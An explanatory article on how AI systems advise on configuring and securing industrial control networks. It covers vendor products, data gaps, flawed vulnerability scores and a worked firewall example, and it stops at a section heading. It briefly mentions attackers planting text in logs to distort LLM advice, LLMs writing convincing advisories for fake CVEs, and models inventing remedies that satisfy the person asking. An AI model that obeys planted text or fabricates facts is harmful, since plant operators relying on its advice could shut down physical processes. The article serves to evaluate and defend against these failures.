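# AI recommendations for configuring and securing industrial control networks: who checks them and how errors are caught

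## Industrial control networks and the cost of a wrong change

Industrial control networks connect the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps at a water utility, breakers on a power grid, and ovens and robots in a factory. Engineers call these computers and networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. AI systems now recommend changes to them. They may suggest a firewall rule or a patch, or draft the security report that a manager signs. These are advisory systems, meaning that a person or another program decides whether a proposal goes ahead. A wrong change to an office network mostly delays work, but in a plant it can cut off the water or start a fire because the network controls physical equipment.

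### What is on the network

The basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, the valve, breaker, switch or motor that acts on the process. Then the sensor measures again. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds and others every few minutes.

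The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors. A supervisory computer, called the control server, collects readings from many PLCs and sends them new set points. In one layout that NIST describes, the server polls field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and a backup control centre is available if the primary one malfunctions. Operators monitor and control the process from screens (human-machine interfaces), engineers program the PLCs from an engineering workstation, and a database called a historian stores the readings. A system that covers a wide area, such as a pipeline or a city's water mains, is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), while one within a single site, such as a refinery, is usually a distributed control system.

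Some plants add a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts a process down when it nears a dangerous state. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators so that it keeps working if the ordinary controls fail. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have one. The safety and control systems used to be physically separate, but some newer designs let them exchange data or combine them in a single device.

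### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers usually sort all this equipment into a hierarchy of levels known as the Purdue model. The levels below, except level 3.5, follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) describes level 3.5 as a later addition to the model that is now common in practice.

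| Level | What sits there | At a water utility, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Billing and email |
| 3.5 | Buffer zone between office and plant | A server that passes copies of plant data to the office |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian |
| 2 | Local supervision | The control server and operator screens |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs a pump |
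| 0 | Field devices | Level sensors, pumps, valves |

CISA calls the model "still a widely accepted framework", but Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues regard it as a baseline that modern installations no longer fit neatly. They give the example of companies that coordinate thousands of small solar plants and batteries over the internet, whose traffic crosses several levels at once and bypasses the plant's boundaries.

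The more flexible scheme comes from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial security. It divides a network into zones, which are groups of devices with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the permitted communication paths between zones. A firewall typically guards each conduit. NIST recommends that firewalls allow connections only between neighbouring levels or zones, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1.

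Staff write such rules by mapping which devices need to communicate with each other, then permitting that traffic and blocking the rest. The method is sound as long as the map is complete, but maps of industrial networks are often incomplete. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Industrial Control System Security Within NASA's Critical and Supporting Infrastructure* (2017) describes control systems that officials believed were physically isolated but that auditors found connected to larger agency networks. At one NASA site, more than 90 control systems shared a single security plan.

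### What can be changed

Firewall and switch rules determine which machines may reach which others, and over which ports, the numbered channels used by different kinds of traffic. These rules matter more in a plant than in an office because many industrial protocols, which control equipment uses to exchange data and commands, have no authentication, as NIST points out. A controller using one of these protocols may obey any machine that can reach it, so the network rules have to block unauthorized access as a password would elsewhere.

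Devices also have their own settings, such as which services they offer and which alarms they raise. NIST advises owners to switch off unused ports and services, but only after testing that the plant does not need them. Account practices also differ between offices and plants. Excessive privileges expose a system to misuse, but NIST's examples of bad configuration also include giving an operator too few privileges to take corrective action in an emergency. NASA's auditors found staff sharing a single login in all but one of the control environments they assessed. Officials said that some of these systems run continuously and cannot tolerate the downtime of logging people out.

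Other changes affect firmware, the software built into a device, or control logic, the program that determines when a PLC opens a valve or starts a pump. An error in control logic directly affects the process. Many PLCs have a physical key switch for this reason, and NIST advises leaving it in "Run" except while someone is programming the device.

A baseline configuration is the recorded, approved state of a device or network. Change management is the procedure staff follow to propose, assess, test, approve, apply and record any departure from it. Without a baseline, a reviewer has nothing to compare a proposed change against. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no approved security baselines in the control environments it assessed.

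### Why office habits fail

Corporate security staff usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability (the system is running). According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, the order reverses in an electrical substation, because a delay of seconds can damage equipment or destabilise the grid. NIST puts physical safety, meaning the protection of people and property from the process itself, ahead of all three. Safety can conflict with security. For example, a screen that locks after five idle minutes is a hazard in a control room, even though it is good practice in an accounts department. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

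Control equipment is often old, which makes it harder to secure. It commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and NIST notes that a system's life can exceed 20. Many old devices have too little memory or processing power for encryption or anti-malware software, and some run operating systems whose makers stopped issuing patches long ago. A plant that installs third-party security software without the equipment supplier's agreement can also lose that supplier's support.

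When a patch exists, both the supplier and the plant need to test it before the plant installs it. Many processes run continuously, so the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead, and the patch may wait for the next scheduled shutdown. Until the patch is installed, or permanently if none is released, the plant relies on a compensating control, a protection used when the weakness itself cannot be fixed. NIST's example is a firewall that inspects the contents of traffic and blocks malware before it reaches a PLC that cannot run anti-malware software.

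Even scanning or testing a network can do harm. IT staff routinely take inventory with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range and records which ones reply. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes two accidents caused by ping sweeps on live control networks. In one, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby started up and swung around 180 degrees. The one person in the room was out of its reach. In the other, the sweep hung a system that controlled integrated circuit production and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. The report also describes a gas utility that hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a part connected to the control system and locked up that system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

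Duggan named no plants and gave no dates. NIST retells all three stories but cites the Sandia report for them, so they rest on a single source. The explanation is still plausible, because control devices have slow processors and sit on slow networks that a scan can flood, and their network software may contain errors that normal traffic never triggers. It is also consistent with an incident at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in August 2006, when the operator had to shut down a reactor by hand after unresponsive PLCs caused two water pumps to fail. Later tests showed that the devices crashed under excessive network traffic. NASA's auditors report that a vulnerability scan made equipment fail and cut contact with an Earth science spacecraft during an orbital pass.

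Duggan recommends less disruptive ways to collect most of the same information. Staff can read the tables that switches and routers already keep, trace the cables by hand, or listen to traffic without sending any. Listening doesn't disturb the network, but it misses devices that stay silent.

### Two updates that went wrong

At NASA, someone applied a security patch meant for standard IT systems to a computer connected to a large engineering oven. The computer rebooted, as is normal after a patch, and this stopped the software that regulated the oven's temperature. The oven overheated, and the fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The reboot also kept the alarm from activating, so the fire burned for 3.5 hours before an employee discovered it.

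The second case is the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. On the afternoon of 7 March 2008, its Unit 2 was at full power when it lost feedwater, the supply that replaces the water a reactor boils off. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the reactor shut down automatically because the water level was low. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark, which is about 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before emergency systems restored it.

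The plant notified the regulator on the first day of the 48-hour emergency shutdown, while the cause was still under investigation, so the notice does not link the shutdown to software. NIST attributes it to an update on a single Windows computer. When the computer rebooted, it reset data on the control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water. Krebs (2008), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the computer was on the plant's business network and that the update was meant to synchronise data between the computer and a control system.

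The accounts do not fully agree, because NIST describes a false reading while the regulator's figures show that the water level did fall. But if NIST and Krebs are right about the cause, a change to an office computer stopped a reactor despite a boundary meant to separate them. Someone looking only at that computer probably could not have predicted this.

None of these accidents involved AI. NIST describes its collection as a limited selection of reported incidents, so it can't show how often routine work disturbs a plant. It does show that a reviewer has to know what equipment is connected to the network. Competent IT departments patch computers and take inventory every week, but whether those tasks were safe in these cases depended on the connected equipment.

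### Who takes part, and what the advice is about

That knowledge is spread over several parties:

- The asset owner is the organisation that runs the plant and answers for its safety.
- Control engineers design and maintain the control system, and typically manage its network too.
- The security team looks for weaknesses and signs of attack.
- An integrator is an outside firm that assembles products from different makers into a working system.
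- The equipment supplier makes the controllers and servers and issues their patches.
- A security vendor sells monitoring and protection tools, possibly including the advisory system itself.

NIST wants control engineers to assess changes together with security and IT staff.

An advisory system can give these people three kinds of advice. Configuration advice covers how to set up a device or network, for example which machines a firewall should let through to a pump controller. Remediation advice covers how to remove or reduce a known security weakness, for example with a patch or a compensating control. The two overlap, since blocking traffic to an unpatched controller is both a remedy and a configuration change. Reporting advice describes the state of the network, for example by listing weaknesses in order of urgency or stating that the plant meets a standard.

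Much of this is work for a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, code or commands from a written request and supplied data. CISA places LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models at levels 0 to 3. An LLM that uses exported data works from a copy of only what someone chose to export. Its reports need checking as much as its firewall rules do. A mistaken report does not operate any equipment, but a manager who reads, wrongly, that every controller is patched will not schedule the shutdown needed to install the missing patches.

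## How AI systems produce configuration, remediation and reporting advice

An advisory system for a plant is a chain of programs, and the LLM usually comes near the end. Earlier programs record network traffic, build a list of devices, look up the devices' known weaknesses and rank them by urgency. The LLM then turns the results, along with any site documents it receives, into a firewall rule, a fix or a report. Each program works mostly from the output of the one before it, so if the first program misses a device, the later ones usually miss it too.

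### Finding the devices

The first step is passive capture, in which a network switch sends a sensor a copy of the traffic passing through it. The sensor sends nothing back, so it avoids the accidents that scans can cause. Software then decodes the messages by deep packet inspection, reading their contents as well as their addresses, so it can distinguish a request to read a tank level from a command to start a pump. Dragos, a US company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, says its software can inspect more than 600 industrial protocols (Dragos, 2026).

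Decoding normally follows fixed rules, because a protocol's specification defines what each byte means. Some suppliers keep their specifications private, and an LLM may help decode those protocols. *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, an article by Insane Cyber, another industrial security company, describes a model that got stuck while working on a supplier's proprietary protocol. The model identified the manual it needed and wrote a working decoder once it had the specification.

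Passive capture misses devices that stay silent, so vendors add other sources. In its sensor datasheet, Dragos (2026) describes controlled queries in a device's own protocol, which it says discover "isolated or low-traffic assets". The queries can come from the sensor, a small program on a Windows or Linux computer, or a program that staff run once on an offline machine. Dragos also imports project files, where engineers keep a controller's program and settings.

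Software merges all this into an asset inventory, ideally with one entry per device that gives its maker, model, firmware version and address. A fixed rule is enough to identify a device that reports its model clearly, but many devices don't. Claroty's *Understanding AI-Powered Cybersecurity in OT Environments* describes devices that transmit imprecise or conflicting product codes, and an AI-driven reference library the company built to identify them. Such an identification is a best match and can be wrong.

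The same traffic also provides a statistical profile of normal communication, including which machines contact a controller and how often. Vendors call this a baseline, but unlike a baseline configuration, it records what happened on the network rather than what anyone approved. It therefore includes an unauthorized laptop that polls a controller throughout the recording and omits a legitimate machine that sends nothing.

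### Finding and ranking the weaknesses

Next, a program compares the inventory with lists of known weaknesses. The main public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each weakness a number, and suppliers publish advisories that name the affected models and versions. The program follows a fixed rule and flags a device if it is an affected model and its firmware is older than a specified version.

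AI can still influence the result through the matching criteria. Dragos' *Building AI for OT Security* explains that the company's analysts use AI to help write these criteria, which customers receive in weekly updates. An error in them could reach many plants at once, and the staff at each plant would see only whether a device had a warning.

The next step is to rank the vulnerabilities, which plants need more than they used to. Claroty says that plants once received about 50 software updates a month and now receive hundreds or thousands, because AI models have become so good at finding vulnerabilities. A plant that waits for scheduled shutdowns to install updates has to choose among them. The usual public measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. Dragos says CVSS scores are wrong for operational technology (OT) 30 percent of the time. Dragos instead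 sorts vulnerabilities into "Now", "Next" and "Never", and puts 3 to 6 percent of them in "Now", the group that needs immediate action. Both percentages are Dragos's own and depend on its analysts' view of what matters in a plant.

A ranking program may use a formula with fixed weights, which a reviewer can recompute, or a trained statistical model, which is harder to check by hand. Both need facts that network traffic doesn't contain. Claroty's list of factors includes how critical a device is, which compensating controls already protect it, and what an attack could do to the physical process. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguard OT Environments with the Power of Precision AI* (2024) describes risk scores that customers can adjust for criticality and for confirmed compensating controls. If nobody enters those facts, the score is based on defaults or guesses.

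### Retrieving documents and writing the advice

An LLM's training covers Modbus, firewalls and pumps in general, but normally not the layout of a particular plant. A search program therefore selects records and passages and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval.

A database can answer some requests exactly, provided the LLM translates them correctly. Dragos' *The AI That Actually Knows OT* (2026) gives the example of a request for all assets first seen in the last seven days, grouped by zone. Searches through manuals, drawings and operating procedures usually rank passages by similarity of meaning, a statistical method that can miss the relevant page. They also can't return documents that nobody has uploaded.

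The LLM then writes its answer one fragment of text at a time, predicting each from its training and from everything in its input. It uses the same process to produce a firewall rule, a list of remedial steps or a paragraph for the board. A program can easily check that a firewall rule has valid syntax, but neither valid syntax nor fluent wording shows that the plant can run with that rule in place.

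A program can produce some reports without an LLM by filling a template with counts from the inventory, and two runs on the same data will give the same report. LLM summaries are easier to read, but the model determines what to include and how to describe it.

### A rule for a pump controller

In an invented example, a water utility uses a PLC to run a pump that fills a tank. The primary control server polls the PLC every five seconds over Modbus, a common industrial protocol that normally uses port 502. Ordinary Modbus has no authentication. A standby control server copies data from the primary over a direct link and contacts the PLC only when the primary fails.

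The utility's advisory system monitors the network for 30 days. During that time, the primary server polls the PLC about 518,000 times and never fails, and no other machine contacts the PLC on port 502. The sensor does not cover the direct link between the primary and standby servers, so the standby is missing from the inventory. The system correctly finds that the PLC would accept Modbus commands from any address and ranks this as urgent. Its search for site documents returns nothing about failover because nobody has supplied the network drawings or the failover procedure.

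The LLM proposes a firewall rule that allows port 502 traffic to the pump controller from the primary control server and blocks it from every other address. It explains that no other machine used the port in 30 days, and that the rule would stop an intruder on any other machine from operating the pump. Both statements are true. The rule also has correct syntax, follows standard security advice, and would not have blocked any legitimate message in the recording.

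The firewall rule works until the primary server fails. The standby then takes over and tries to poll the PLC, but the firewall drops its messages. Operators can no longer see the tank level or control the pump from their screens. The PLC keeps controlling the pump with the logic it already holds, and the utility may have to send someone to the site.

Even a much longer recording could miss the standby server's traffic. If the primary fails once a year on average, at random times, the chance that a 30-day recording contains no failure is e^(−30/365), or about 92 percent. The utility would need to record for about three years to have a 95 percent chance of capturing at least one failure. A deliberate failover test during the 30 days would have shown the standby server's traffic immediately. A device query or an imported project file might have revealed that the server existed, but the system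 would still have had to infer that the server needs port 502.

### What current products do

Vendors' own documents describe AI assistants at different stages of development. Dragos released EmberAI, an assistant inside its monitoring platform, in June 2026. Nozomi Networks, another monitoring company, offers its customers a similar assistant, Vantage IQ, which runs on an LLM that the company describes as private to each organisation (Nozomi Networks, 2026). Claroty is still building its equivalent, Claire.

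Nozomi's Arc runs on the plant's Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Nozomi Networks says Arc's latest release can respond automatically to threats on those machines. Arc also checks their settings against the US military's configuration guides, according to Nozomi Networks' *Perform Safe OT Security Configuration Assessments at Scale with Nozomi Arc*.

Palo Alto's guided virtual patching comes closest to the pump example. A virtual patch is a compensating control that uses the firewall to block attacks on a vulnerable device. The product recommends threat-prevention profiles, which set which malicious traffic the firewall blocks, and least-privilege policies, which permit only the traffic a device needs. The rule for the pump controller is a least-privilege policy. Palo Alto uses machine learning and deep learning to detect threats and generative AI for the plain-language interface, so an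 LLM may have little to do with choosing the policy.

| Product | Takes in | Puts out | Can it apply a change? | What the maker says about human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos EmberAI | The customer's asset, vulnerability and traffic data, plus Dragos's research | Answers, priorities, recommended next steps, incident summaries | Not among its listed functions | The person responsible "must own the final decision" |
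| Nozomi Networks Vantage IQ | The customer's asset, communication, vulnerability and threat data | Ranked alerts, remediation guidance, summaries for executives | Not among its listed functions | The launch announcement sets out no review step |
| Nozomi Networks Arc | Data from the computers it runs on | Threat responses and checks of settings | Yes, it can respond to threats automatically | Nozomi describes the automation as safe for operations |
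| Claroty Claire (in development) | Device data from passive capture and active queries | Recommendations for reducing risk | Claroty would allow autonomy for low-risk, reversible tasks | Humans remain responsible for consequential decisions |
| Palo Alto Networks guided virtual patching | Device inventory and risk assessment | Recommended firewall profiles and policies | It recommends policies for firewalls to enforce | The customer has "full control and audit trails" |

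These documents are marketing, and their claims of benefit should be read that way. Dragos says that EmberAI lets every analyst perform like an OT expert from the first day. Nozomi Networks' *To Close the OT Cybersecurity Skills Gap* promises that analysts and operators "never miss a critical issue". Neither document supports its claim with measurements. Palo Alto says its product protects devices without downtime, which is plausible when installing a virtual patch but not when a policy blocks traffic the plant needs.

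Another problem with the promises of human control is that vendors market these products to people with little experience of industrial security. Dragos wants AI to turn IT security staff into "proficient entry-level OT security analysts", and Nozomi offers its assistant to teams new to the field. Nozomi cites a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS in which only 9 percent of respondents worked entirely on industrial security. So the person who "owns the final decision" may have bought the tool because they lacked the expertise to make that decision alone. At the invented utility, such a person might not know to ask about a standby server.

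Executives can get AI-generated reports without going through an analyst. Nozomi says they can obtain board-level information by talking to Vantage IQ, with "no technical translation required". Claroty likewise says an advantage of its tool interface is that executives need not wait for an analyst to finalise a report. If a summary is wrong, its first reader may be an executive who is less able than an analyst to spot the error.

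### Connecting a general model to plant data

A plant can also connect a general model, such as Claude or Microsoft Copilot, to its existing monitoring system. Several vendors support this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to outside data and programs. An MCP server publishes a list of functions, called tools, with a description of each. The model's output names a tool and supplies its inputs, the server runs the tool, and the result is added to the model's input. The available tools therefore largely determine what data the model can receive and what actions it can trigger.

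Dragos offers an MCP server for cloud and on-site installations, an arrangement it calls "bring-your-own" AI model. Its *OT-Native Cybersecurity Integrated Across the Microsoft Ecosystem* (2026) describes analysts using Copilot to query plant data this way. Claroty's server gives models access to the asset inventory, network traffic, vulnerabilities, detected threats and login records, with access controls and an audit log. It can also connect to agents that open work tickets or start playbooks, which are prepared sequences of response actions. If one of those playbooks changes a firewall, a model without direct access to the firewall could still trigger the change.

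*Tenable OT Security MCP Server* (aqamahn, 2026) describes a more cautious design. The program was contributed to an exchange run by the security company Tenable and is not an official Tenable product. It has 59 tools for reading data and 71 for changing it. The server leaves the write tools off the model's list unless the owner enables them. Even then, each one only previews its change by default, and destructive actions need a second confirmation. The server logs every attempt and does not proceed if it cannot write to the log. No tool can start a scan of live equipment.

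The write tools change the monitoring system's records and policies, not the program in a PLC. That is safer, but a model could use them to hide a device or mark a finding as resolved, and later advice would then be based on the altered record. One of the reading tools lists parts of the network that the monitoring system has been set not to watch. In the pump example, a reviewer who saw the standby server's subnet on that list would have a reason to distrust the 30-day recording.

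Cisco (2026) instead uses an agent that runs inside the plant, at level 3, and relies on an LLM in the cloud. The agent gets information from device logs and over SSH, an encrypted remote login, and follows written troubleshooting procedures called runbooks. Cisco's examples of problems include duplicate addresses and mismatched network settings. SSH can be used to send commands as well as read settings, so the permissions on the agent's account matter a great deal.

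Insane Cyber also connects Claude to its monitoring software through MCP. By default the model receives addresses, ports, traffic patterns and signs of threats, and a customer can opt to let it analyse the raw traffic. The company claims that a model took about ten minutes to do a first pass of an investigation that would have taken one of its best analysts roughly 120 hours. The 120 hours is its chief executive's estimate rather than a measured time, and the ten minutes exclude the time an expert needs to judge the result.

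The company's account of its procedure is more useful. Staff take the model through 11 to 15 stages, and the model may not draw inferences from the asset inventory until the inventory is complete. Each conclusion is also labelled as observed, inferred or assumed. For the pump controller, these labels would separate the sensor's record of the primary server polling the PLC from the assumption that no other machine will ever need to do so. The LLM's explanation does not distinguish between the two.

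### Anthropic's program and the extent of use

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced a larger effort, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, on 8 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Through it, Anthropic offers its most capable models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect OT. Of the eleven founding partners, four are consultancies (Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC), five are security companies (Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks, Insane Cyber and CrowdStrike) and two make industrial equipment (Rockwell Automation and Hitachi). *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the partners will use these resources to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. A water utility, for example, would get help through its consultant, security vendor or equipment supplier.

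Anthropic calls critical infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The company is starting with a small group of providers to learn which strategies are practical. Finding weaknesses is probably not the main constraint. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that known flaws can stay open for years because patching needs an outage. Sabin found it unclear how partners would test and deploy fixes without disrupting utilities, or who would pay for the computing.

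On the same day, Anthropic launched a free scanner for open-source software. It sends maintainers reports with suggested fixes, and no human reviews the reports first. Johnson reports that some organisations had asked for everything the model found, including unreviewed findings. A software maintainer can usually test a suggested fix on a copy of the code, which is much harder to do with a running plant.

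The number of plants that use AI advice is harder to estimate. Industrial Cyber's *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveys adoption, reported benefits and emerging risks. Nozomi Networks, which sells such tools, distributes the report. Dragos, which sells monitoring and so has a commercial interest in the figure, says fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have visibility and monitoring in place. If that is roughly right, it limits the use of products that depend on monitoring data. The figure would not capture an engineer at an unmonitored plant who pastes a firewall configuration into a general chatbot and asks what to change.

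## The errors these recommendations contain

The bad rule for the pump controller came from a gap in a recording, and every later program worked as designed. Other errors start in a supplier's advisory, in patterns the LLM learned from text about office networks, or in the wording of the final report. A reviewer who reads only the finished rule can't see most of these sources of error. The available measurements come largely from office systems and exam questions, so they are better evidence of which errors to expect than of how often they will occur in a plant.

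### Devices and traffic missing from the data

Incomplete monitoring is common and leaves devices out of the inventory. Dragos' *Launched* reports that only 46 percent of the company's assessments in 2025 found adequate network monitoring. A slide in Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) instead gives 46 percent as the share with visibility gaps. The two claims conflict, but under either one, about half of the assessed sites had incomplete monitoring.

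Engineering files can fill some of the gaps if the model reads them correctly. An electrical substation's configuration files, for example, record when a protective relay connects to two networks that everyone believes are separate. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 30 tasks based on these files, such as finding relays that bridge two networks or spotting undocumented equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 95.7 percent of the tasks and the much smaller GPT-5 nano solved 46.7 percent. With tools written for substation data, GPT-5 nano rose to 79.1 percent and the other four models scored between 94.7 and 97.4 percent. Newer models probably do better, but the results still suggest that a plant running a small model on its own hardware, perhaps to keep its data private, should expect many more reading errors than one using a large model.

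Even when the device inventory is complete, a traffic recording can miss connections that known devices rarely use. Suppose a plant tests a backup controller every 91 days. A 30-day recording that starts on a random date has about a one-in-three chance of including the test. The advisory system can't determine from the recording alone whether a missing connection is unnecessary or just infrequent.

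Attackers can also falsify data. Text they plant in logs or device names can distort an LLM's advice. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network operations, lists manipulated prompts and compromised operational data among the threats.

### Wrong and missing data in advisories

Even with a perfect inventory, the system depends on what suppliers and public databases publish about each weakness. Dragos checks these publications every year, but its figures for 2025 don't agree. In a February 2026 press release, Dragos said that 25 percent of the vulnerabilities had incorrect CVSS severity scores. Its later briefing and its *OT Vulnerability Management* both put the share at 15 percent, and elsewhere the company has used 30 percent. The briefing labels 64 percent of the corrections "more severe" and 31 percent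 "less severe", so a plant can't fix the problem by discounting every score.

Rating a vulnerability's severity is partly a matter of judgement. A CVSS score has eight components, such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the attack can stop the device. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT* (2026) compares the values chosen by ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial advisory team, with those chosen by NIST's analysts for 40 vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the two agreed on 238 of 320 components, or 74 percent. Three months earlier they had agreed on 267, or 83 percent (NIST, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT*, 2025).

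Some of the disagreements would change what a plant does. For the vulnerability CVE-2025-54156, ICS-CERT judged that an attacker could alter data and stop the system but could not read anything confidential. NIST's analyst judged the reverse, noting that the description identified no effect on integrity or availability. An office might rank the two versions about equally, but a water utility would treat the first as a threat to its pumps and the second as a minor data leak. An advisory system that imports only one of the scores cannot detect the disagreement.

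Missing advice is a bigger problem than wrong scores. Dragos reports that about a quarter of the advisories in 2025 offered no patch or other mitigation (it gives both 25 and 26 percent), and that it had to supply mitigations missing from the vendor's advisory in 52 percent of cases. Dragos sells that service, so it has an interest in a high number. But when an LLM retrieves an advisory without a remedy, it must either generate one from general knowledge or report that it has none, and a generated remedy is more likely to satisfy the person who asked.

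A system can miss vulnerabilities because the source it relies on doesn't list them. CISA published a record 508 industrial advisories in 2025, covering 2,155 vulnerabilities, according to the security company Forescout. But only 22 percent of the year's vulnerabilities had a CISA advisory, down from 58 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2023, according to ICS Advisory Project data cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs*. Published advisories can also become outdated. In January 2023 CISA stopped updating its advisories on Siemens products and began sending readers to Siemens instead. If Siemens later adds a controller to the list of affected models, a system that reads only CISA's version will report that controller as safe.

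The opposite error is treating too much as urgent. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) counts 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities with high or critical scores in 2024 and 2025. Attackers are confirmed to have weaponised 29 of them, or 1.3 percent. A system that ranks by severity alone would lead a plant to plan outages for many weaknesses that attackers have ignored, although some attacks surely go unconfirmed and weaknesses nobody has exploited yet may be exploited later.

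### Office assumptions

Much of the computer security text used to train LLMs is about offices. A simple mistake that results, which Dragos describes and people also make, is to classify operator screens and engineering workstations as IT because they run Windows. A system that makes this mistake may recommend automatic updates and an idle-screen lock for the computer an operator uses to watch a boiler. Dragos, which sells an industrial alternative to IT security tools, also argues that those tools were not designed for places "where the wrong action can stop a turbine".

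Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, measured how models' knowledge changes as questions move from office IT to industrial systems. They collected multiple-choice questions from professional certification exams and used 80 percent, a typical pass mark, as the human standard. An answer counted as correct only if the model selected every correct option and no wrong one.

| Questions about | Result |
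|---|---|
| General IT security | Leading models had perfect or nearly perfect scores |
| Cisco networking | Top models met or passed 80 percent |
| General OT security concepts | Many top models passed |
| The IEC 62443 standards | One model passed, with 81 percent |
| Configuring Fortinet's security products | No model passed; the best score was 62.4 percent |

The weakest result was on questions about setting up and managing Fortinet firewalls, which are the closest to the job of writing a firewall rule. The model that passed on IEC 62443 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The later Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower, so progress in general ability had not reliably carried over to this material.

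These scores may understate how well a current advisory system would do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger in most fields. The questions came from websites where candidates share exam items, often the hard or surprising ones. An advisory system can also retrieve the firewall's manual, whereas the tested models had to rely on memory. The order of the results will probably change less than the scores, because there will still be more text about office networks than about any one supplier's industrial equipment.

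### Invented facts

When an LLM lacks a fact, it may make up a plausible one. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real vulnerability identifiers (CVE numbers) and 100 fake ones, and asked for the title, affected product, severity and description of each. ChatGPT wrote believable advisories for 96 of the real numbers and 97 of the fake ones. When they asked it directly whether the fake numbers were real, it identified none of them as fake. For the real vulnerabilities, 95 percent of its descriptions had nothing to do with the originals.

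One person graded the answers, and ChatGPT had no database to consult. Commercial advisory systems normally have one, so the experiment mainly shows what can happen when a lookup returns nothing and the model answers anyway. For example, an engineer who mistypes one digit of a CVE number might receive a complete remedy for a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

Retrieval replaces this problem with a smaller one, which is that the model may rely on the wrong document. In an experiment described in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025), researchers asked models about 500 vulnerabilities but supplied the record of a different vulnerability each time. The models relied on the wrong record much as they would have relied on the right one. In a plant with two generations of the same PLC, a search could easily return the advisory for the newer model. The LLM would then recommend a firmware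 version that the older PLC can't run and cite a genuine document for it.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, built a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business and the humanities, and its main index penalises a model for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

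In November 2026, the hallucination rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The model ranked second in factual accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but it often guesses when it lacks the answer. In late October, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall gain to fewer hallucinations.

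Astra's 59 percent hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the other 40. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. A second model that answers only 20 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 percent of the rest gives about three wrong answers and declines 77 times. The second is safer to consult but much less useful. In one version of its ranking, Artificial Analysis lists a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent, but that rate alone would not justify choosing it to configure a firewall.

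The hallucination rate also changes quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Other tests measure something different under the same name. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent within hours. A vendor that advertises a low hallucination rate should therefore say which test it used.

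These numbers don measure how often plant advice is wrong. The questions in AA-Omniscience test general knowledge, while an advisory system works from a plant's records and may give bad advice because those records are incomplete. The advice for the pump controller contained no invented facts, so even a model that never guessed could have written it.

### Valid rules that miss the intent

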